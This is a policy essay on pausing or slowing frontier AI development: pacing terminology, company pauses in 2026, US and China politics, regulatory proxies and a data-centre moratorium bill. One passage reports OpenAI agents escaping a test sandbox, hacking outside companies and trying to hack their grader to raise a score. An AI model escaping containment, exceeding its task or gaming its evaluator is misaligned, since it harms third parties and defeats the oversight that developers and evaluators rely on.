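# How precisely an AI pause could be targeted, and what precision costs politically

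## What it means to pause or slow AI development

Proposals to pause or slow AI development would limit how quickly companies build more capable AI systems. Some would work through national law, others through agreements between governments or between companies. Supporters want time for safety research, security and public oversight to catch up with the technology. Opponents argue that a slowdown would delay AI's benefits and that rivals would continue anyway. The restrictions could range from banning a single use of AI to idling most of the industry's computers. Understanding these differences requires some knowledge of what AI companies do.

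### How companies build and run a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems of its time. The best known are large language models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. A handful of mostly American companies build frontier models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress and proposes policy, estimated in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) that Chinese developers were about four to eight months behind American ones. It added that much of China's progress comes from imitating American models and using methods that American researchers discovered.

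Developers first test new designs, data and training methods on a small scale, because full-sized attempts cost too much to repeat often, and keep what helps. They then start the training run, the computation that produces the model. Computers pass an enormous quantity of text and other data through the model and adjust its internal numbers, or parameters, to improve its predictions. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software shifts the parameters towards whatever scored well. Inference is the running of a finished model, whether to answer a customer's question or to work for hours as an AI agent (a model set to carry out a long task with software tools).

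All of this uses compute, meaning computing power counted in operations or in chips, and the same chips can often do any of it. The AI Futures Project therefore separates the compute that serves outside customers from the compute that goes into making models more capable. The second category includes training, experiments and the AI systems that a company runs for its own research, so inference can belong to either category. A hospital that uses a finished model to summarise records and a laboratory that uses the same model to write training code are doing technically similar work, but the effects on future AI development are very different. A rule that covered only training runs would miss the laboratory's internal use, while a cut to all computing would also affect the hospital.

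That internal use is now the main reason for the debate. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* reports that AI systems write software, analyse experiments and help develop future models, while people remain in control. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help build more capable successors, each of which can do more of the work on the next. Suppose, for illustration, that one generation of models takes twelve months to build and that each new model halves the time to the next. Three further generations would then arrive within eleven months, and an inspector who needed a year to examine each model would never catch up.

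Nobody has shown that the real numbers look like that, and slow experiments or scarce chips could hold the process back. Insiders differ on how far along it is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation. He sees evidence that outsiders do not, but he also has a product to sell. Employees of AI companies who had signed an open letter two months earlier were more guarded, saying only that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research and that the resulting acceleration is hard to predict.

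### Pause, slowdown, ban and delayed release

A pause is a halt to a particular kind of AI development, for a fixed or open-ended period. The term is vague unless both the period and the kind of development are specified. It could mean a six-month halt to training runs above a certain size, or an open-ended halt to all work that improves a company's best models.

In a slowdown, AI development continues but produces results later than it otherwise would. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described this in September 2026 when he wrote that AI progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". *The problem with slowing down AI*, an Associated Press report in The Times of Israel, quotes him as adding that safety precautions and monitoring carry significant costs that would be well worth paying.

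A ban, unlike a pause, has no planned end, but it is not necessarily broader. A ban on helping customers make biological weapons would leave almost all of a developer's work unaffected. At the other extreme, some campaigners have argued for a total stop to frontier development, which they hope would last for decades.

A delay in release, finally, keeps a finished model from some or all customers. In the two months before late July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models went out of service for several weeks under US export controls. OpenAI had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers after officials judged that it had similar capabilities. Such a delay can keep a dangerous tool from people who would misuse it, but it does much less to slow development, because the company can still use the withheld model in its own research.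 According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk also thought that research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could choose to withhold new capabilities from the public.

In 2026 the word "pacing" largely replaced the older terms. The AI Futures Project defines it as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction, whether one country or several, build AIs "above a specified capability level". The definition covers the capability level, the jurisdiction and the timing, but not the means. Under one of the group's proposals, a government could require companies to spend a minimum share of their compute, say 70%, on serving outside customers. The higher the share, the less compute remains for building better models, and at 100% the rule amounts to a pause. The group concedes that some progress would continue even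 then, because human engineers could still find ways to run existing models more cheaply and companies might stockpile training data before the rule took effect.

In the AI Futures Project's usage, a pause is the extreme case of pacing. Company leaders tend to treat the two as opposites. Altman says that pacing does not mean stopping, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The AI Futures Project's usage is more practical because it places mild and severe measures on one scale and directs attention to what each measure would halt. It also helps prevent a confusion that spoiled an earlier round of the debate.

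### From whether to how

That round began in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, organised an open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the companies could not arrange it quickly, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported. The signers included Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, The Decoder reported at the time. The institute's page eventually showed 31,810 signatures.

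The letter's request was narrower than its reputation suggests, covering only training above one threshold and leaving existing models and smaller new ones alone. But many people who signed wanted something else. Later in 2023, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on pausing AI among people who all considered the technology dangerous. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* reports that the organisers could find nobody to defend the letter's proposal. One common objection was that six months would gain little. Some participants preferred a pause timed to fall just before AI became dangerous, others one that lasted until a regulator was in place, others a total stop, and others no pause at all. David Manheim, who took part, concluded that the terms had been misleading and that many opponents were arguing against something the supporters had not suggested.

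Amodei also thinks the idea "made little sense back then", but for a different reason. He writes that the question was always what anyone would do with the extra time, and that the models of 2023 were too weak to act coherently in the world, let alone deceive people or mount cyberattacks. Researchers could therefore learn little from them about the failures that mattered. Amodei is judging in hindsight, and his company kept building throughout. He also leaves aside using a pause to prepare politically, which doesn't require capable models to study. His comparison with 2026 is easier to accept, because by then the failures had begun to happen.

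The most serious of them came to light on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). One was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for much of the industry, and another was Modal Labs, a computing provider. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test and acted autonomously to raise their score. According to Amodei, they also attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the grader evaluating them.

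Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries about the same behaviour in a more capable system. He suggests that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over large numbers of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, though he offers no calculation for this forecast. The breach happened during a company's internal testing, so a rule that applied only at public release would not have covered it. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training.

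About a week later, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that the world could use to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not propose a pause or a slower pace, and they left open whether anyone should use the tools. Their request covered only automated AI development, the feedback loop described above, rather than AI in general. They argued that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together.

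One early copy of the statement lists 1,171 signatures. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 a day after publication and reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the text. He also reproduces figures from Andrew Trask, who used an early count of signers and staff numbers from LinkedIn to calculate that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's, and 1.9% of Google and Google DeepMind's. By that measure the signers were a small minority, though they included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and several of Anthropic's founders.

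The careful wording brought together people who disagree about almost everything else. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that he does not know whether slowing development will ever be necessary, but that having no plan for doing so would be negligent. His colleague Micah Carroll wants the option of an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI signer is "not in favor of stopping". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, found the statement too soft. He objected that phrases such as "emerging risks" could refer to present-day security problems or to human extinction. Mowshowitz agrees that the ambiguity is deliberate and thinks it was right. Because of that ambiguity, the signatures show wide support among senior staff for preparing to slow down, but very little about which activities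 those people would be willing to restrict.

OpenAI as a company has gone further, calling for an international organisation that could make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed". Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the call in a post, which Gizmodo reported in *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

Amodei's essay of September 2026 supplied an outline of how this might work. He wants companies to take adequate time to make their models safe and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so, without a halt to training or technical progress. The plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

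- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. The Indian Express adds the practical details: desks in the offices, access badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, and Altman said that OpenAI would follow.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination raises legal difficulties, Amodei writes, and would need government support.
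- The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, China above all, while keeping up restrictions on exports of advanced chips.

For the third step, he ranks possible agreements by how hard they would be to reach. The most feasible, in his view, is a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing of models before release would be harder to agree on, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement harder still. The hardest would be a full pause, or something near it, in which governments substantially limit the overall rate of AI development. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to the design because a handful of powerful laboratories in one country would be setting the limits for everybody.

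Amodei's ladder implies that narrower restrictions are easier to agree on. The AI Futures Project orders its proposals for the United States almost the other way round. It puts a complete temporary pause first because that is the simplest rule to impose and needs almost no preparation. Finer rules, which depend on trained auditors and reliable measurements, come later. The two rankings are compatible because Amodei is considering what rival governments would sign, while the AI Futures Project is considering what one government could enforce. Together they suggest that precision may make a measure easier to negotiate but harder to enforce.

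A government that slows AI development could restrict only a few dangerous activities and let the rest of the industry continue, or it could stop most of the industry's work to be sure of stopping the dangerous part. The choice depends on three questions. How precisely can a restriction on AI development be targeted? What political difficulties does precision create when a measure has to be enacted, agreed with other states, enforced and kept in force? And what can governments and companies prepare in advance, so that a regulator who has to act quickly has a better option than a broad halt?

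## Will governments end up slowing AI development?

The choice between narrow and broad restrictions matters only if somebody is likely to restrict AI development at all. One argument for preparing now is that a slowdown will probably come eventually, whatever today's leaders say about it. The argument has five steps:

1. AI systems continue to become more capable.
2. The more capable systems cause serious incidents or social disruption.
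3. Voters, officials or the companies themselves come to want restraint.
4. Governments or companies have the means to act on that wish.
5. Some restraint therefore follows.

Each step depends on the earlier ones, so the final result can be unlikely even if each step is likely. If each of the first four steps had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that all four held would be about 41%. That figure is only an illustration, and it leaves out other routes to the same result, such as a company slowing down as a precaution before anything has gone wrong.

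"Some restraint" could also mean that a company pauses part of its own work, that a government requires companies to slow down, or that several governments agree to slow down together. Companies paused parts of their work more than once in 2026. The US government, which has authority over most frontier developers, has refused to impose a general slowdown, and talks between governments are at an early stage.

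### Rising capabilities and their consequences

There is plenty of recent evidence that AI systems are still improving. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, after its largest training run yet, which used more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing). According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. Three months later, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reported that an AI-written solution to the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, had thrown mathematicians into disarray.

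Brockman was promoting a product, and a mathematical result is weak evidence of how AI will perform in a hospital or a ministry. Progress could also slow if chips, electricity or investment ran short, and the pressure for a legal slowdown would then probably ease too. For the near future, though, continued improvement is the most likely of the five steps to hold.

It is harder to say whether the improvement will cause incidents serious enough to change policy. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was one of several cyber incidents. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) says every major AI laboratory had reported recent ones by mid-August, and Amodei acknowledges similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic. Landymore describes a later series of hacks that coincided with major technology outages. Some were clearly carried out with AI, while others were only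 suspected to be.

These events alarmed the companies but did not persuade the White House. An incident would probably have to do more damage before a government required a slowdown, and investigators would have to trace that damage to AI with some confidence. People would also have to believe that slower development would have prevented it. A large cyberattack might instead lead to better network security or harsher penalties for the attackers, without slowing AI research.

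Some researchers doubt that a decisive moment will come. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet. In their view, its effects depend on how quickly businesses and institutions adopt it, which takes decades, so societies have time to deal with the harms as they appear, mostly through ordinary regulation, liability and better defences. If they are right, there may be many AI accidents without any single one leading a government to slow AI development generally.

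The Hugging Face breach fits this picture only partly. It happened during a company's own testing, before slow adoption could act as a brake. But OpenAI responded largely with familiar security measures, such as stronger isolation and tighter network restrictions, and if those work, the episode will look like an ordinary engineering failure. A more damaging breach despite the new controls would be much better evidence that restraint is coming.

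### What companies have already paused

OpenAI's response to the breach is the most detailed example so far of a company stopping some of its own work. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later restored code execution in a more restricted form and assessed each job before letting it resume.

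OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In its August statement, the company said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued after the two weeks.

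OpenAI gave another reason for caution on 7 August, when it announced that, after internal tests, it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its unreleased Astra model. Its Preparedness Framework, a set of safety rules it wrote for itself, required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. A White House official confirmed that OpenAI had told the administration voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

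OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. OpenAI says it restarted the run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place, while still holding back some smaller experiments. The run was for future versions of Astra, and OpenAI released the first version six days after the restart, so customers noticed little of the pause.

In September OpenAI again paused training and evaluation, this time of its most capable models. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company later described the "real competitive cost" of doing so. The monitoring OpenAI introduced over the summer also adds an estimated 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers.

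Anthropic's main delay was a precaution. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had moved its next frontier model's pretraining, the stage before reinforcement learning, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend) and to protect its weights from theft. No incident had prompted the decision, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others.

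UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic postponed the start of a training stage and continued smaller-scale research in the meantime. Some reports misleadingly described this as a delayed release. Anthropic had released new versions of two models, Fable and Mythos, on 9 November.

People who study the pace of AI differ on how much the delay matters. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The two judgments are compatible. A six-week delay can take away a good part of a company's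 lead over its rivals but hardly change when somebody builds a dangerous system, because research continues in the meantime.

Outsiders also have little means of checking the delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on the blog Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can see when pretraining begins. The post also gives some evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic had already told investors, in a 26 October filing for its share listing, that it had put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month", and false statements in such a filing carry legal risk. Even so, Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough to go ahead. Amodei presents the company's voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

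The weakest version of the conclusion, that companies will pause parts of their own work, has therefore already come true. The pauses lasted weeks and left most research running, and the companies decided when to end them. They show that a developer can stop selected work without closing down, but a company facing a stronger rival or a shortage of money might be less willing to do so again.

### Why some companies want a rule and Washington does not

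A company that pauses alone bears all the disadvantages, while its competitors share the benefit of a safer industry and may gain customers. OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. When OpenAI announced its August pause, Altman wrote that the industry should coordinate on "shared safety standards", according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026). A legal requirement would solve part of this problem, since every company under the same government would have to slow down together.

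This helps explain why rival executives have supported restraint. Altman and Musk backed Amodei's call in September. On 30 November Amodei went further and asked for the US government to have the power to temporarily halt the development of advanced systems, The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports. Hours later, in OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) should become relative to people, but also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". The executives agree that there should be a limit somewhere but have not agreed that a government should slow them down now.

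Commercial pressure may also weaken their support. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November, according to UA.News, so it now has outside shareholders who expect growth. It warned them in its filing that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A Tech Trenches post suggests that the talk of danger is partly marketing and notes that Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the announcement. The post adds that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is poor evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

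President Donald Trump has been a much bigger obstacle. Two days after the executives' September appeal, he told reporters in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He called the people asking for a slowdown a negative force. Trump regards AI as a contest with China and wants as little regulation as possible (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). He and his allies dismiss the executives' warnings as exaggerated or self-serving.

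The administration has nevertheless accepted that companies need some controls. Later in September it reached the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Officials met the companies again on 3 December and announced deadlines for carrying it out, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

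None of these steps limits how fast a company may develop AI. The December meeting made the accord more specific without changing the president's position on a slowdown. The accord could still make a later requirement easier to enforce, because auditors would already know the companies' systems. Amodei welcomes the accord but considers voluntary promises inadequate, since a single company that abandons them could endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

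Congress could act without waiting for the president to take the lead, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto. In September, Garekar described Congress as divided and inactive, and thought major safety legislation was unlikely before a serious incident. The Business Times reports that large Democratic gains in the November midterm elections and growing public concern have since improved the prospects for safety legislation. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. At the end of November, lawmakers were negotiating over whether to add tighter export controls on AI technology to a defence bill that had to pass by the end of the year. Those controls would slow China's developers but not American ones.

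The US government is more able than willing to slow AI development. The AI Futures Project believes that the government could already require companies to slow down, although some of the project's proposals might need approval from Congress. The export controls that took two Anthropic models out of service for several weeks in 2026 are a partial precedent. The administration rejects a general slowdown but was willing to interrupt particular models when it saw a security reason.

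A mandatory slowdown in the United States therefore looks unlikely under present conditions. A severe incident or a new president could change that, though Trump's term runs until January 2029. One-year and ten-year forecasts should therefore differ a good deal.

### The China objection

Trump's main argument against strict rules is that they would let China catch up, and many people who fear advanced AI share that worry. If an American law slows the companies within its reach while Chinese developers carry on, China will catch up and may then take the lead. Dangerous systems would still be built, perhaps a little later, but an authoritarian state would control the best of them and have the military and economic advantages they bring. The United States would also have lost most of its influence over how anyone else builds the technology. Amodei cites the same concern in rejecting a pause: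 "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

The strength of this objection depends on the size of the American lead. Amodei generally puts the lead at six to twelve months, and the AI Futures Project puts it at four to eight. However, the project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Catching up would take longer than the current gap because Chinese developers would have no newer American models for distillation (training a model on another's outputs) and would have to make more of the discoveries themselves. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz says he thinks the lead is larger than Amodei estimates, especially if China had to advance the frontier on its own.

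Rapid American progress can also help China through theft. The AI Futures Project judges that American companies are far from secure against a determined state, so China might soon steal a more capable American model. Slowing new capabilities while quickly improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and Amodei wrote that this was typical of what AI tools were uncovering across the industry. The total includes flaws of unknown severity, but it suggests that companies could make good use of extra time.

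The United States can also try to slow China directly. Amodei wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment, cut off remote access from China to data centres, and take stronger measures against distillation. According to InfoCom, he argues that tighter controls would preserve the American lead and let companies develop their models more carefully. If the controls work, they weaken the case against a domestic slowdown. They could also make China less willing to negotiate a joint slowdown.

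These replies support a short slowdown better than a long one. China would draw level in a year, so a country that spent the whole year on a slowdown would have no lead left. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that slowing down aggressively early might leave less room to slow down later, when the systems could be more dangerous. It proposes that the United States speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent, which would require companies that could restart quickly and good information about Chinese laboratories.

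The one-year estimate is also a judgment and could be wrong. If the true figure were six months, a three-month halt would still leave the United States ahead, but a nine-month halt would not. So the China objection is a strong argument against a long slowdown by one country, but a much weaker one against a brief slowdown or a requirement that delays companies by a few weeks.

### Could several governments agree?

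The AI Futures Project estimates that domestic measures alone can delay AI development by a year or so, while an international agreement could delay it by years and potentially decades. An agreement would be harder to reach, since the United States and China would have to accept the same auditors and each would need to be confident that the other was complying.

Whether an agreement is necessary depends on how long it will take to make advanced AI safe. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years, and does not expect researchers to learn within a year or two how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence. A country with a modest lead might gain most of the needed time on its own if Amodei is right, but not if Lifland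 is.

One of the AI Futures Project's own examples supposes that developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that careful domestic regulation reduces this to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. The group chose these numbers for illustration, and they are much higher than many experts would accept. People with such fears want an international agreement even if the United States regulates well, because much of the risk could remain.

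The AI Futures Project suggests that China might follow an American slowdown even without a treaty, because it also wants AI development to go safely. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate. If that failed, he would resume development as slowly as the competition allowed. Nobody has tested whether China would respond this way. Its leaders might see an American pause as a chance to get ahead, or suspect that the United States was continuing its work in secret.

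Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. This is a small start, since a hotline can reduce confusion after an accident but doesn't limit what either country builds. Garekar thinks significant global cooperation is unlikely before a major incident. Even an incident might not be enough, because each government could blame the other or conclude that it needed stronger AI of its own.

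### How likely does a slowdown have to be?

The argument is strong for voluntary pauses, weaker for a mandatory slowdown and weakest for an international one. A government can prepare without first working out how likely a slowdown is, because preparation can be worth its cost even if a slowdown is improbable. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that training auditors and testing procedures would cost $100 million, and that having them ready would avoid $10 billion of unnecessary disruption if a slowdown came. Preparation would then pay for itself on average if the chance of a slowdown was above 1%, since 1% of $10 billion is $100 million.

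The calculation leaves out the possibility that preparing for a slowdown could make one more likely, since a government with trained auditors and tested procedures may find it easier to impose. For people who think any slowdown would be a mistake, this is a reason against preparing. It matters less to those who only doubt that a slowdown will happen, and they would still benefit from the preparation if one did.

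OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 suggests how being unprepared can disrupt a company's work. OpenAI had to rebuild the environments in which it trained and tested its models, and some of the work that depended on them stopped in the meantime. In mid-August a significant number of jobs were still waiting for secure environments, and OpenAI was giving priority to moving its safety research.

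## What makes a restriction precise or blunt

Most of the research jobs that OpenAI stopped in the summer of 2026 were probably harmless, but the company had not yet assessed each one and could not tell which were risky. A government that restricts AI development will have the same problem across a whole industry.

A restriction is precise when it stops the conduct that creates a risk and leaves other conduct alone. A restriction can fall short of this by catching harmless conduct, which lawyers call over-inclusion, or by missing harmful conduct, which they call under-inclusion. Most rules do both. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explains why in *Playing by the Rules* (1991), using the example of a restaurant that bans dogs. The owner wants guests to eat in peace and relies on the generalisation that dogs disturb people. The ban therefore turns away a quiet guide dog and does nothing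 about a noisy guest.

When a rule stops only the largest training runs, raising the size threshold spares more harmless runs but can also let more dangerous ones through. Suppose companies carry out 1,000 training runs in a year, ten of them dangerous, and a rule stops the 50 largest. If eight of the dangerous runs are among those 50, the rule stops 42 harmless runs and misses two dangerous ones. Stopping only the 20 largest might catch six dangerous runs and 14 harmless ones, but miss four dangerous ones. To reduce both errors, the regulator needs a criterion that tracks danger more closely than size does. If a single missed run could be catastrophic, the blunter rule might still be the better one.

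Lawmakers can fix a restriction's criterion in advance or leave it to later judgment. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow contrasts a rule against driving faster than 55 miles per hour with a standard against driving at an excessive speed. The rule takes more work to write but less to apply, because somebody has to work out what the standard means in each case. Rules therefore save work overall when the conduct happens often. Isaac Ehrlich and Richard Posner had earlier argued in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974) that a detailed rule gives people and courts more certainty but takes more work to produce and goes out of date as conditions change.

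Frontier AI looks suited to a standard by Kaplow's test, because developers start so few large training runs that officials could judge each one individually. But courts usually apply a standard after the event, which would be too late to prevent a catastrophe. A regulator would have to judge each training run before it began, which would require experts, evidence and access to the companies. Without these, it may be able to enforce only a fixed numerical threshold.

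### What regulators can measure

Nobody can directly measure how dangerous a future model will be, so regulators restrict a proxy, something measurable that correlates with danger. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a legal article on how governments decide which models to regulate, lists several candidates: scores on standard tests, revenue, number of users, how people use a model, its number of parameters, and the number of floating point operations (FLOPs, or arithmetic steps) used to train it.

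Each proxy misclassifies some models. A threshold based on user numbers can cover a popular model that is harmless and miss a dangerous one that a company keeps for internal research. Test scores measure danger more directly, but they exist only after somebody has built the model, and a developer who wants to stay under a limit has a reason to run weak tests. A company can estimate training compute before a run begins, and an inspector can compare the estimate with the company's chips and electricity use. This is largely why so many laws and bills rely on compute.

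The choice of proxy settles only part of a measure's precision. A measure can be narrow or broad in five respects:

- The activity it restricts. This could be all computing, all training, training above a certain size, or a single use such as designing pathogens.
- The actors it binds. It could apply to everyone, to companies above a certain size, or to one company that has failed an inspection.
- Its strength, which can range from a tax or a small delay to a complete halt.
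- The condition that starts it. Some measures begin on the day they become law, others only when a test or an incident shows a particular danger.
- Its duration, which can depend on a date, on evidence that the danger has passed, or on some unrelated event.

A measure can be narrow in one respect and broad in another. The open letter of March 2023 was narrow in the activity it covered, but it was meant for every laboratory in the world, it called for a complete halt, and its six-month length was not tied to how long any safety problem would take to solve. OpenAI's slowdown of Astra was narrow in every respect, since it applied to one model at one company, began with a test result, and was to end when the right safeguards were in place.

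Precision also depends on which risk a measure is meant to reduce. Felipe Calero, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, divides the industry into four layers: deployment of finished models, training, research and development, and computing infrastructure. He argues that a restriction should act on the layer where the risk arises. Mass unemployment, for instance, would come mostly from deployment, so a limit on training would address it only indirectly.

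### A moratorium on new data centres

One of the broadest proposals before the US Congress would stop the construction of AI data centres, the buildings full of chips where companies train and run their models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the bill on 25 March 2026. Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, called it "a reasonable pause to the development of AI".

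The text of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, however, restricts the building of data centres but not AI development itself. A site counts as an AI data centre if it meets either of two tests. The first is that its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. The second is that its maximum power exceeds 20 megawatts and it is equipped either to deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or to use liquid cooling.

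The power and cooling test doesn't mention AI. Power and cooling are reasonable clues because AI chips are hot and densely packed, and an inspector could check both from building plans without knowing what software the owner intends to run. But a large liquid-cooled supercomputer for climate research would qualify too. An earlier bill in the U.S. Congress instead defined a covered data centre by its computing capacity, with a threshold of 10^20 operations a second. Capacity is closer to what matters for AI, but it is harder to judge from outside the building.

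The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would stop data centre construction and upgrades as soon as it became law. Existing data centres could continue all their work, including training the next frontier model. A company short of chips could move some from serving customers to research, so the first effect might be worse service for customers and no delay to research. The moratorium would affect frontier models more over several years, because larger training runs need more chips than existing sites can hold. The ban on upgrades could matter sooner. The bill counts server racks as part of a data centre but does not define an upgrade, so officials or courts would have to decide whether a company could replace old chips with new ones.

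A data-centre moratorium would also restrict harmless activities. Calero objects that it would affect deployment as much as training, and that it would hold back specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and carries little risk. He adds that if weaker AI spreads more slowly, institutions get less practice in coping with it before stronger systems arrive.

Companies might respond by building abroad. The bill tries to prevent this by banning exports of computing hardware for AI data centres or other large-scale AI work to any country without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, would qualify at first, so the ban would also restrict a great many foreign hospitals, universities and businesses that use AI.

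The conditions for ending the moratorium are its least precise part. Congress would have to pass laws ensuring that the federal government approves AI products before release, that workers share in the gains from AI, and that there are policies to prevent job losses. The laws would also have to ensure that future data centres do not raise electricity bills or worsen climate change, and that they have local consent, provide union jobs and receive no subsidies. One of the laws would have to end the moratorium expressly. Only the requirement for approval before release concerns dangerous AI systems, so a dispute about subsidies could keep construction frozen even after Congress had solved the safety problem.

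A halt to new data centres is a blunt way to prevent a dangerous training run, but a fairly precise way to stop data centres from driving up local electricity bills. Its sponsors might not regard the bluntness as a defect, since they also want to protect electricity customers, workers and the environment.

Neither chamber has passed the bill. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee on the day Sanders introduced it (official print, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers*, 2026). Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version on 24 June (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). In March, WRTV reported that the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026).

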